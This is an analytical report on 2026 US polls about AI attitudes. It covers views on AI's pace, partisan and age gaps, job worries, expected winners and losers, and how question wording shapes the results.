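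The polls' other questions help narrow down why people said AI was advancing "too quickly." In the follow-up poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Even if all of them also answered "too quickly," they would account for only 22 of the 65 percentage points for that answer, so at least 43 points, or about two-thirds, came from people who did not share that fear. The same calculation can be done for other worries the polls asked about.

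| Worry | Share who expressed it | Smallest possible share of "too fast" or "too quickly" respondents who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would kill everyone (follow-up poll) | 22% | 66% |
| AI will affect me personally for the worse (follow-up poll) | 35% | 46% |
| AI's effects on the economy will be mostly or entirely negative (follow-up poll) | 41% | 37% |
| Very or somewhat worried about jobs the family depends on (May poll) | 51% | 28% |

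These are minimums, and the true shares are almost certainly higher, since the overlap is unlikely to be complete. None of the four worries can be what everyone meant by "too fast." The age breakdown also suggests that the answer measured more than worry about jobs. YouGov (2026) reports that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about jobs they rely on, compared with 51% of all adults, yet they were the age group least likely to say AI was moving too fast. Some people who said "too fast" also saw benefits in AI. In the follow-up poll, 65% agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things "that we cannot even imagine today," so at least 30% of the sample held both views.

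People may also have different things in mind when they judge AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI*, from the newsletter secondraven, repeated an earlier poll with 500 American adults, then used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of. It concluded that they weren't evaluating the same "AI." The study is small and uses its own method, but the finding is plausible. Polls also differ in what they ask about. Fox News asked whether the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, while the 51% in Quinnipiac University (2026) said development was faster than they had *expected*, which people happy with the pace could also say.

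A follow-up question could clarify much of this, but it should first let people answer in their own words. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which interviewers asked people what they most wanted in a job. Given five options, 59% chose important work that brings a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, 21% gave the nearest equivalent, and nearly 60% gave an answer outside the five options. If a pollster guessed at people's reasons for saying "too fast" and offered them as options, one reason could likewise come out on top because it was on the list.

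Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) shows that open questions are feasible on a national scale. The consulting firm recorded 1,087 adults speaking their answers about AI in March and April, then transcribed and sorted the answers. YouGov could similarly ask everyone who chooses "too fast" an open question, such as "What is AI moving too fast for?" It could then turn the common answers into a list in random order, allow more than one choice and include "something else." A second question could ask whether people would rather see AI slow down or see laws, schools and employers catch up. Both would have to come after the pace question so that they didn't influence the answer to it.

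## How answers differed by party, age and income

In the May poll, most Democrats, Independents and Republicans said AI was moving too fast, as did most young and old adults. The widest published gap was 15 points, between adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over. Young adults were the least likely to say "too fast" and the most likely to expect economic gains for everyone, but most of them worried about jobs they rely on. Other surveys help explain this worry but cast doubt on the idea that young adults are the most hopeful about AI.

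### Which gaps are larger than chance

YouGov reports each group's weighted share of the May sample, which allows a rough estimate of the group's margin of error. Democrats made up 29% of the sample, Republicans 31% and Independents 28%, while 20% were under 30 and 23% were 65 or over. The poll's effective sample was about 783, so those shares are equivalent to 227 Democrats and only 157 adults under 30. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is then about ±6.5 points for each party group, ±7.3 for adults 65 and over, and ±7.8 for adults under 30.

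The margin on a gap between two groups is wider still.

| Answer and groups compared | Results | Gap | Estimated margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast: 65 and over, under 30 | 79%, 64% | 15 | ±9.6 |
| Too fast: Democrats, Republicans | 77%, 68% | 9 | ±8.0 |
| Too fast: Democrats, Independents | 77%, 69% | 8 | ±8.2 |
| Gains for everyone very unlikely: Democrats, Republicans | 48%, 31% | 17 | ±8.7 |
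| Gains for everyone very unlikely: Democrats, Independents | 48%, 40% | 8 | ±9.2 |
| Very or somewhat worried about jobs: under 30, everyone older | 60%, about 49% | 11 | ±8.6 |
| Very or somewhat worried about jobs: family income under $50,000, higher incomes | 56%, 47% | 9 | ±7.4 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term impact: Democrats, Republicans | 59%, 46% | 13 | ±9.0 |
| Optimistic about AI's long-term impact: under 30, 45 to 64 | 33%, 19% | 14 | ±8.8 |

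The margins of error are rough because they assume that the weights vary as much within each group as in the whole sample. The age gap on pace would exceed its margin even if that assumption were fairly far off. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is just above its margin and the gap between Democrats and Independents is just below, but these results are too close to call one gap real and the other noise. Rounding alone could change either gap by up to a point. If YouGov also counted as Independents the 12% of respondents who named another party or weren't sure, the margin on the gap between Democrats and Independents would shrink to about 7.5 points, and the gap would exceed it. YouGov's description of Democrats as "slightly more likely" than the others to say "too fast" is about right.

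The parties differed most on whether everyone would gain from AI, but the 17-point gap is only in the share who gave the strongest answer. Majorities in all three groups thought gains for everyone were unlikely, so Democrats differed partly in how firmly they said so. Among adults under 30, 45% thought such gains were very or somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. That gap is at least 12 points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

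### The party gap was wider by September

Democrats were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast each time, but the size of the gap changed.

| Share saying AI is moving too fast | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| May poll | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| Follow-up poll | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | – | 54% |

In the follow-up poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell to five points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between Democrats and Independents was 12 points, but Independents were also much more likely than Republicans to choose the new don't-know option. Together, the two YouGov polls support only a modest difference between the parties.

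The September gap was much larger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans among 2,140 adults interviewed from NORC's probability panel. The margin of error on that gap would be under eight points even if each party made up only a quarter of the sample. Democrats answered much as they had in May, so nearly all of the difference between the two gaps comes from Republicans.

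Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the time of the AP-NORC poll, Trump had pushed back against slowing AI down, citing competition with China. The questions also differed. YouGov asked about AI in general, while AP-NORC asked about its development in the United States, which may have made some Republicans think of the race with China. Because the polls used different wording and different panels, they can't show how much of the 14-point drop among Republicans was a change of opinion.

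Other surveys suggest that part of the party gap depends on who is in power. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way. In a CBS News (2026) poll that YouGov conducted two days after the Economist/YouGov poll closed, 52% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said government policy would certainly or probably make sure that AI is used appropriately.

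Democrats and Republicans differed less on AI's overall effect than on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July. In it, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, a gap within the margin of error.

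Which party is in power can't fully explain the partisan gap. In CBS News polling, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI would reduce the number of jobs available. Confidence in AI companies was equally low in both parties in 2024, but in Pew's February survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly.

### Were young adults really more relaxed?

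YouGov's follow-up poll found the same age pattern, but weaker. In that poll, 28% of adults under 45 said AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. The margin of error on that 10-point gap is about six points.

Pew's February survey showed almost no age pattern. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. It gives margins of error of ±4.3 points for adults under 30 and ±3.0 for those 65 and over, so a 15-point gap would have been hard to miss.

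Pew offered a "not sure" option and the May poll did not, which may explain much of the disagreement between them. Older people seem to use that option more. When Pew asked about AI's impact on society, 21% of respondents aged 65 and over were unsure, compared with 8% of those under 30. If the same shares were unsure about AI's pace and 63% of each group said "too quickly," that would be 68% of the young and 80% of the old among people with an opinion, close to the 64% and 79% in the May poll. Many older people who had to choose in May may have been unsure.

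Surveys differ on how young adults compare with older ones in their views of AI's long-term impact. In the May poll, adults under 30 were the most optimistic age group, though more of them were pessimistic than optimistic. In Pew's survey they were the most negative, with 48% expecting AI to be bad for society and 14% expecting it to be good, compared with 35% and 15% of the oldest group. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over.

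The polls' results by age differ most on data centers. In YouGov's follow-up poll, adults under 30 were the age group most supportive of building data centers in their own communities, with 32% in favor and 50% opposed. In the Annenberg survey a few weeks later, they were the most opposed, with only 8% supporting new data centers in their area and 70% against. They had also been the most opposed in Annenberg's previous round, in February and March, so a sudden change in opinion in June is unlikely to explain the difference.

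YouGov's young panelists may therefore be friendlier to AI than young Americans in general. The opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 test were also especially inaccurate for this age group, though they may not have included YouGov's. Random clicking is unlikely to be the cause here, since at most about 3% of under-30s in the May poll chose "too slowly." The results for young adults deserve more caution than those for any other group in the poll.

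Young adults are becoming less at ease with AI. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that the share of adults under 30 who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026. Among adults aged 65 and over, the share was 59% both times. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, when it was eight points above the national figure.

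### Does using AI make people less worried about it?

Young adults use AI more, and people who use it tend to think better of it. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, versus 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Familiarity might explain why young adults are less likely to say AI is moving "too fast."

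But the difference in use between age groups is too small to explain the gap in opinion. If use alone determined opinion, each group's mix of heavy users, light users and nonusers would make 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of those aged 65 and over negative about AI. That four-point gap is much smaller than the 15-point gap on pace in the May poll. The actual gap in negative views also ran the other way, with the younger group 17 points more negative than the older one. It is also unclear whether use shapes opinion or opinion shapes use, since people who dislike AI have good reason to avoid it.

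### Why the young worried more about jobs

Among adults under 30, 60% worried about jobs and 45% expected gains for everyone. These seemingly contradictory views could come mostly from different people. The shares add up to 105%, so as few as 5% of the group could hold both.

Retirement is the best-supported explanation for the age gap in worry about jobs. YouGov asked about jobs "that you and your family depend upon," and many older people no longer depend on one. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, and it put people who weren't working in a separate category.

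| Age | Worried, all adults | Not working | Worried, among those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% | about 31% |

The youngest adults were 21 points more worried than the oldest, but the gap almost disappeared among people with jobs. The figure for older workers is based on only about 80 people, so the close match is partly luck, but retirement clearly explains a large part of the difference.

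It is harder to tell whether young adults fear for entry-level work in particular. The most worried workers in the Annenberg survey were aged 30 to 49, which counts against the idea. But those figures cover only people with jobs, so they leave out people who can't find a first job, whom a shortage of entry-level work would hurt most. YouGov's question is also broader, so a 20-year-old's answer may reflect worry about a parent's job that they depend on.

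Questions about jobs in general also show no consistent pattern by age. Adults under 30 were the least likely age group to expect fewer jobs in the CBS News poll, at 57%, but the most likely to expect a negative impact on employment in the Annenberg survey, at 69%. The two questions are different, since AI could lower pay or make it harder to start a career without reducing the total number of jobs.

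The trend is clearer among young adults, who increasingly expect AI to reduce jobs. Pew found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup, asking about the next ten years, found a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year. These increases are consistent with growing difficulty in starting a career, but Gallup also found a nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59, few of whom are looking for entry-level work.

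Worry was also nine points higher among families with incomes under $50,000 than in the higher-income group. Young people often earn less, so age could explain part of this gap, but it can't be the main reason. If adults under 30 made up 30% of the lower-income group and 12% of the higher-income group, age would explain only about two of the nine points. Retired people, who also often have modest incomes, would reduce that effect.

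Lower-income families may also worry more because losing a job would hurt them more, even if they think it no more likely than other people do. A CBS News poll hints at this: 73% of white adults with a four-year degree expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of those without one. People with degrees tend to earn more, so the groups most pessimistic about the job market may not be the most afraid for their own households.

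## How views on jobs and shared gains go with pessimism about AI

In the May poll, people who were very worried about jobs their families depend on were about twice as likely to be pessimistic about AI as people with no such worry. Pessimism was even more strongly associated with doubts about shared economic gains. Neither association shows that economic fears make people pessimistic, since people who already dislike AI may expect the worst from it on every subject.

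### Who the pessimists were

Among people who thought AI was likely to create economic gains for everyone, 55% were optimistic about its long-term impact on society, while 69% of those who thought such gains unlikely were pessimistic. YouGov doesn't report what share of the first group was pessimistic, but one can calculate it from the other figures it published.

Of every 100 adults, 64 doubted that everyone would gain, and 69% of those doubters, or about 44, were pessimistic about AI. Since 51 of the 100 were pessimistic, the other 7 must have been among the 36 who expected shared gains, or about one in five of that group (19%). The same subtraction gives the number of optimists among the doubters.

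| Out of 100 adults | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone likely | 20 | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| Gains for everyone unlikely | 5 | 44 | 15 | 64 |
| Total | 25 | 51 | 24 | 100 |

Because YouGov rounds its percentages, the true share could be from about 16% to 22%. These respondents' views may be consistent, since someone can expect AI to make everybody richer and still think it will be bad for privacy, schools or friendships.

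Pessimism about AI was also more common among people who were more worried about jobs. Pessimists made up 74% of the very worried, 48% of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried at all. The 39-point gap between the very worried and the unworried has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov combined the somewhat and slightly worried, so the results don't show whether pessimism rises steadily with worry or jumps mostly among the very worried.

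About one in six pessimists were not at all worried about family jobs. If worry caused the entire difference in pessimism between the groups, removing it would lower overall pessimism by 16 points to 35%, the level among the unworried. More than two-thirds of the pessimism would remain.

### Why the links don't show what causes pessimism

YouGov writes that these factors "help explain" why pessimists outnumber optimists. That is plausible, but pessimism about AI could also shape people's views on jobs and shared gains. Someone who distrusts AI because of, say, fake videos or a nearby data center may be more likely to believe that it will take jobs and enrich only a few. Expecting everyone to gain is also a large part of being optimistic about AI, so a strong link between answers to the questions about shared gains and AI's long-term impact is almost guaranteed.

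A third factor, such as a lack of experience with AI, could also produce both doubts about economic gains and general pessimism. In a March survey, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey that spring, only 8% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to help the economy, compared with 28% of heavy users.

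AI use is a weaker explanation for the link between pessimism about AI and job worry. In the same Annenberg survey, 26% of nonusers, 27% of light users and 31% of heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Nonusers were less likely to have a job, but among people with jobs, the shares were still fairly close, at roughly 46%, 38% and 42%.

General pessimism about the world could also explain why these views go together. In the May poll, 62% of respondents said the country was on the wrong track. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that 57% of Americans thought the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. People who feel this way might answer all four AI questions pessimistically without basing one answer on another. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a similar pattern,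 in which people who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs.

As a group, the youngest adults don't fit the link between worry about jobs and pessimism about AI, so the link should be read with caution. In the May poll, they were the most worried about jobs in their families and also the most optimistic about AI. Young adults who worry more may still be more pessimistic, but something else about the age group must have outweighed their worry.

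### What better evidence would look like

Interviewing the same people more than once would help show whether worry about jobs comes before pessimism about AI. YouGov's weekly polls don't provide such data, because each one may draw different people from the opt-in panel. The case that worry comes first would be stronger if people who became more worried about jobs in spring tended to become more pessimistic by summer, while early pessimism did not predict later worry. That still wouldn't prove it, because news of a wave of layoffs could affect worry at once and general opinion of AI a little later.

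The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Their opinions of AI's impact on the country were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean the first answers perfectly predicted the second and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them. But the center asked about people's own jobs only in the first round and about AI's effect on employment in general only in the second, so nobody can use these interviews to test whether rising worry about jobs came before rising pessimism.

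The two rounds show that a specific objection to AI can spread without making people more pessimistic about AI overall. Between them, opposition to local data centers rose by 12.5 percentage points among the same people, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Fear for one's job could have a different effect, since it concerns people's income.

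An experiment would deal with third factors. A pollster could have a random half of respondents read a credible forecast of job losses and the other half read something neutral, then ask everyone about AI's long-term impact. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike in age, party, temperament and everything else, apart from small random differences.

The effect might be hard to detect. If the forecast moved 20 people in every 100 from "not worried at all" to "very worried," pessimism would rise by only about eight points, even if worry caused the whole 39-point gap between those groups. With a sample the size of the May poll's, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about seven points. Reading a forecast also can't reproduce months of fearing a layoff. To study that, researchers would have to follow people through actual job cuts and compare them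 with similar workers whose employers made none.

A cheaper test would be to change the order of the questions. YouGov's published list puts the question about long-term impact right after the one about jobs. Asking a random half of respondents about long-term impact first would show whether thinking about layoffs affects their answers.

### Worse for the country than for me?

In May, 51% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about jobs their own families rely on. YouGov compared this with a result from February, when 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. YouGov suggests that Americans may be somewhat less worried about their families than about the national job market, or that some don't depend much on jobs.

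That pair of figures is weak evidence, because one measures what people expect and the other how they feel. Someone can be sure that jobs will disappear without being very worried about it. The gap also reverses if people who are slightly worried are counted as worried.

Other surveys strengthen the evidence for the gap, including a poll of 2,511 working-class voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power. The New Republic published the poll first, and Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* also covers it.

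| Survey | About the country | About oneself or one's family |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February and May | 63% expected fewer jobs | 51% were very or somewhat worried about jobs their family depends on |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 70% expected fewer job opportunities | 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer and spring | 58% expected a negative impact on employment | 29% of adults, or about 41% of those working, were worried about losing their job or hours |
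| Working Families Power | 73% were worried about US job losses | 62% were concerned about effects on themselves or people close to them |

The gap is widest in the Quinnipiac poll, which asked only about a person's own job, and narrowest in the Working Families Power poll, which included people close to the respondent. This is to be expected, since most people have several relatives and friends who work. Of the four comparisons, Quinnipiac's is also the least affected by differences in who answered, because the same survey covered both questions and employed people were no more hopeful about the job market than everyone else. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer opportunities and 32% were concerned about their own job, compared with 73% and 22% of blue-collar workers.

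Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school, observed that people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. But people could be right to expect both fewer jobs overall and to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still have theirs. By that standard, 30% is a high share of people to be worried about their own jobs. That share was 21% a year earlier, when 56% expected fewer job opportunities, so people have become more worried about their own jobs as well as the country's.

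In the follow-up poll, 41% expected AI's effects on the US economy to be mostly or entirely negative and 17% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive. When asked about AI's impact on them personally, 35% said negative and 37% said positive. Adults both under and over 45 were more pessimistic about the economy than about themselves. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) notes that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many subjects.

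The answer options probably exaggerated the gap. People could say the effects on the economy would be equally positive and negative, and 22% did. The personal question had no such option, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or say they weren't sure. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 22% had called the economic effects positive, the result would have been 39% positive and 41% negative, still slightly worse than the personal result.

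In its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) offered the same answer options when it asked about AI's impact on society and on respondents personally. It found that 40% of adults expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one. Negative answers therefore led by 24 points for society and 8 points for respondents themselves. Because the answer options matched, this is better evidence than YouGov's of a gap between the two views, and it suggests a smaller gap.

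When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The even split in the follow-up poll may therefore be partly due to its wording or to YouGov's online panel. Most people in these surveys may well be less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on the country, but it isn't clear that they are optimistic.

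The gap could have several causes. People know their own work well enough to see which parts a chatbot does badly, but they know other people's jobs mostly from the news. Retired people can expect a bad job market without having a job to lose. The personal question also covers much besides money, such as help with letters, hobbies or medical questions, so some people may have weighed those benefits against a poor outlook for the economy.

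Americans also distinguish between growth and jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but people who didn't think it would create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30.4 points. Both questions were about the country, although Berkowitz describes the result as a gap between AI's collective and individual effects. The answers are consistent with expecting a richer economy with less work, but they leave open who would get the money.

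### Who people expect to win and lose

The May poll doesn't show which groups Americans expect to gain or lose from AI, because its question about economic gains mentioned only "everyone." TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* names low-paid workers as losers and high earners and tech giants as winners, but YouGov published no question about any of these groups.

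In June, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, and asked who would benefit from "widespread use of AI at work." According to the group's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% said it would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said most or all of the benefits would go to workers. One in seven thought nobody would benefit. The sponsor has a point of view, but small quirks of wording can't explain a 45-point gap. The survey left out retired people and others outside the workforce, so it doesn't describe all Americans. It also compared owners and executives with workers, not high-paid workers with low-paid ones.

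The survey's results by income cover only what workers expected for themselves. Four in ten of those earning more than $100,000 thought AI would help them and improve their job. Among those earning less than $50,000, more than one in five thought it would make their job worse, and another 10% thought it would replace their job, twice the share among high earners. Low-paid workers were therefore more likely to expect to lose out, though only a minority did. Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect replacement, at 12% and 4%.

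Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) describes another poll of workers earning under $50,000, by the firm HarrisX and the job-training nonprofit Merit America. Of these workers, 48% saw potential in AI and 52% were fearful or unclear about how it could affect their jobs. The 52% combines fear with uncertainty, so it does not mean that most were afraid.

In the Working Families Power poll, majorities expected AI to hurt truckers and delivery drivers, retail and service workers, office and administrative staff, and writers, designers and other creative workers. The list includes both low-paid jobs and some that pay well and require a degree, so the voters polled seemed to think AI would hurt more than just low-paid workers.

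Pollsters have mostly asked about technology companies' motives and whom they represent. In the CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks simpler. Quinnipiac asked whether AI development was being led by people or organizations "that represent your interests." 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. These questions don't measure how much money people expect the companies to make.

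Some people connect these views on their own. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes a woman who expected AI to make the wealthy wealthier "while the bottom half sinks lower." Selected quotations like this one can't show how common the view is.

### Which workers has AI affected so far?

Well-paid workers report more benefits from AI. *Who Benefits from AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, cites Census Bureau figures for people who have used AI. Of those earning more than $150,000, 53% said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000. Among college graduates, 21% said AI had already changed their field of work, compared with 5.1% of people with only a high school diploma.

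Part of the difference is in who uses AI at work. Quinnipiac found that 62% of employed people with household incomes above $200,000 used it for work, but only 11% of those below $50,000. AI tools are unlikely to make people more productive if they don't use them. Heavy use might also make well-paid workers the first to lose their jobs if AI begins to replace people instead of helping them. That may be why white-collar workers in the poll were more concerned about their own jobs than blue-collar workers were.

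AEI also cites a survey of 81,000 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The largest reported gains in productivity were at both ends of the pay scale, so low-paid workers who take up AI may benefit a good deal. But people who choose to use Claude and answer its maker's survey are not typical workers, and they were judging their own productivity. Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily mean higher pay, because an employer may keep the extra profit or need fewer people. The survey therefore can't show whether the 51% who expected owners and executives to benefit were right.

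Surveys of AI users and employed people also miss much of the possible harm, because someone who has lost a job no longer reports on it. The Groundwork survey included unemployed people, and 41% of them said AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed workers. Some of them may have lost their jobs to AI, but people who have struggled to find work for other reasons may also be quicker to blame AI.

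## What other 2026 polls found about AI

Most other pollsters who asked about AI's pace in 2026 also found that a majority thought it was too fast, though a smaller majority than the May poll's 71%. Fox News found about six in ten in January, Pew Research Center found 63% in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and AP-NORC found 64% in September, according to Labow. The exception is a poll for the news site Politico, which *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) lists at 44%.

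### The pace questions side by side

| Poll | Sample | Asked about | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters from a voter file, mostly by phone | Use of AI in the US | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults, probability panel | AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
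| Politico, April 11–14 | 2,035 adults, online | AI | 44% | – | – | – | – |
| May poll | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| Follow-up poll | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | Opt-in panel | AI | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, probability panel | AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

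Fox News reported separate figures for the pace of AI's use (59%) and for voters who lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it (63%). Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, combines the two results by writing that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, an earlier article on the same polling site, keeps them separate. The 59% belongs in the comparison because it is about pace.

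### Why the figures still differ

Leaving out people with no opinion moves the results of these polls further apart, so don't-know options do not explain the differences between them. With Politico set aside, the share saying "too fast" ranges from 59% to 71% when those people are included and from 60% to 75% when they are left out.

Part of the problem is that the adjustment assumes people with no opinion would have divided like everyone else if forced to choose, which is probably wrong. The undecided in YouGov's follow-up poll seem to have come about equally from "too fast" and "right pace." If Pew's 16% undecided had also split evenly between those answers, its result would have been 71% too fast, 27% right pace and 2% too slow, exactly the same as the May poll's. The exactness of the match means little, since the surveys were taken three months apart. But Pew recruits its panel at random,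 so the similarity is some evidence that YouGov's volunteers were not wildly unusual.

AP-NORC's poll is harder to reconcile with the May poll. Almost everyone in it gave an opinion, so its 64% can be compared directly with YouGov's 71%. The margin of error on that seven-point gap is only about four points. The share content with the pace was 27% in both polls, but the share saying "too slow" was 2% in May and 8% in September, according to the AP story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026).

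Fox News is the only other pollster to find that many people saying "too slowly," at 6%. Fox News and AP-NORC both asked about AI in the United States, while Pew and YouGov asked about AI in general and never found more than 2%. As with the party gap, mentioning the country may have made people think of the race with China, or Republican opinion may have shifted over the summer. Fox News got its 6% in January, before any such shift, which lends some support to the wording explanation.

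Fox News also asked about the *use* of AI, and its poll had the largest share of people content with the pace. A voter could be alarmed by what AI companies are building and still think that offices and schools are adopting it at a sensible pace. The sample of registered voters is a less likely explanation. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, and Fox News found people aged 65 and over especially likely to say "too quickly," so the sample should have raised the share giving that answer.

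The two probability panels suggest a figure between the mid-60s and the low 70s when people have to choose. If YouGov's panel inflated the May result, it probably did so by several points at most.

### Politico's 44%

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,035 adults online for Politico from April 11 to 14, according to Guavy's *Public Skepticism of AI and Crypto May Pose Challenge for Tech-Backed Candidates*. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 42% said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 49% of those who voted for Kamala Harris. The gap is similar to the one between the parties in the May poll, but both shares are surprisingly far below the 71% of Americans who said in that poll that AI was moving too fast.

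Politico's article, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, calls the 44% a "plurality," so the other 56% must have been spread over at least two answers. The result could still fit with the other polls if many of those people had no opinion. For the 44% to equal 60% to 75% of people with an opinion, between 27% and 41% of the sample would have had to choose no side. In Pew's survey, 16% did.

Another question from the same poll suggests that this is possible. Public First found that 43% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 33% thought the reverse, leaving 24% with neither view. When NBC News asked registered voters a similar question a few weeks earlier, 57% chose the risks and 34% the benefits, leaving 9% (The Washington Times, 2026). Registered voters may have firmer opinions, but a 15-point gap is large. If 24% of Public First's sample also took no side on pace, the 44% would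 be 58% of the rest, close to Fox News's 60%.

So the most likely explanation is that Public First made it easier not to take a side, perhaps by offering a neutral answer or a prominent "don't know." This is an inference from a different question. Alberto's list doesn't include the wording of the pace question or the other answers, so the 44% should not be averaged with the other figures.

### Harm, benefit and trust

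Pollsters have asked more often whether AI will do good or harm than whether it is moving too fast. They got more negative than positive answers every time, but the gap varied widely. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 and found a much narrower gap than it had found earlier in March.

| Poll | Effect on | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
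| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| YouGov, March | Society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| YouGov, March 31 – April 2 | Society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Society, over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | The US, over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Society | 39% | 52% | 9% |

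The positive share almost doubled between YouGov's two surveys, while the negative share barely changed. The surveys offered different answers, and Americans did not suddenly warm to AI in the few weeks between them. In the first survey, the positive answers were "mostly" and "entirely" positive, and the middle answer was "equally positive and negative." In the second, the milder positive answer was "somewhat positive," and the middle one was "neither positive nor negative." Someone who expects large benefits and slightly smaller harms could reasonably have chosen "equally positive and negative" in the first survey and "somewhat positive" in the second.

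Gallup's 9% and Quinnipiac's 34% also can't be compared directly, because over half of Gallup's respondents said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, an answer Quinnipiac didn't offer. The negative share varies less across these polls, but still ranges from 39% to 55%.

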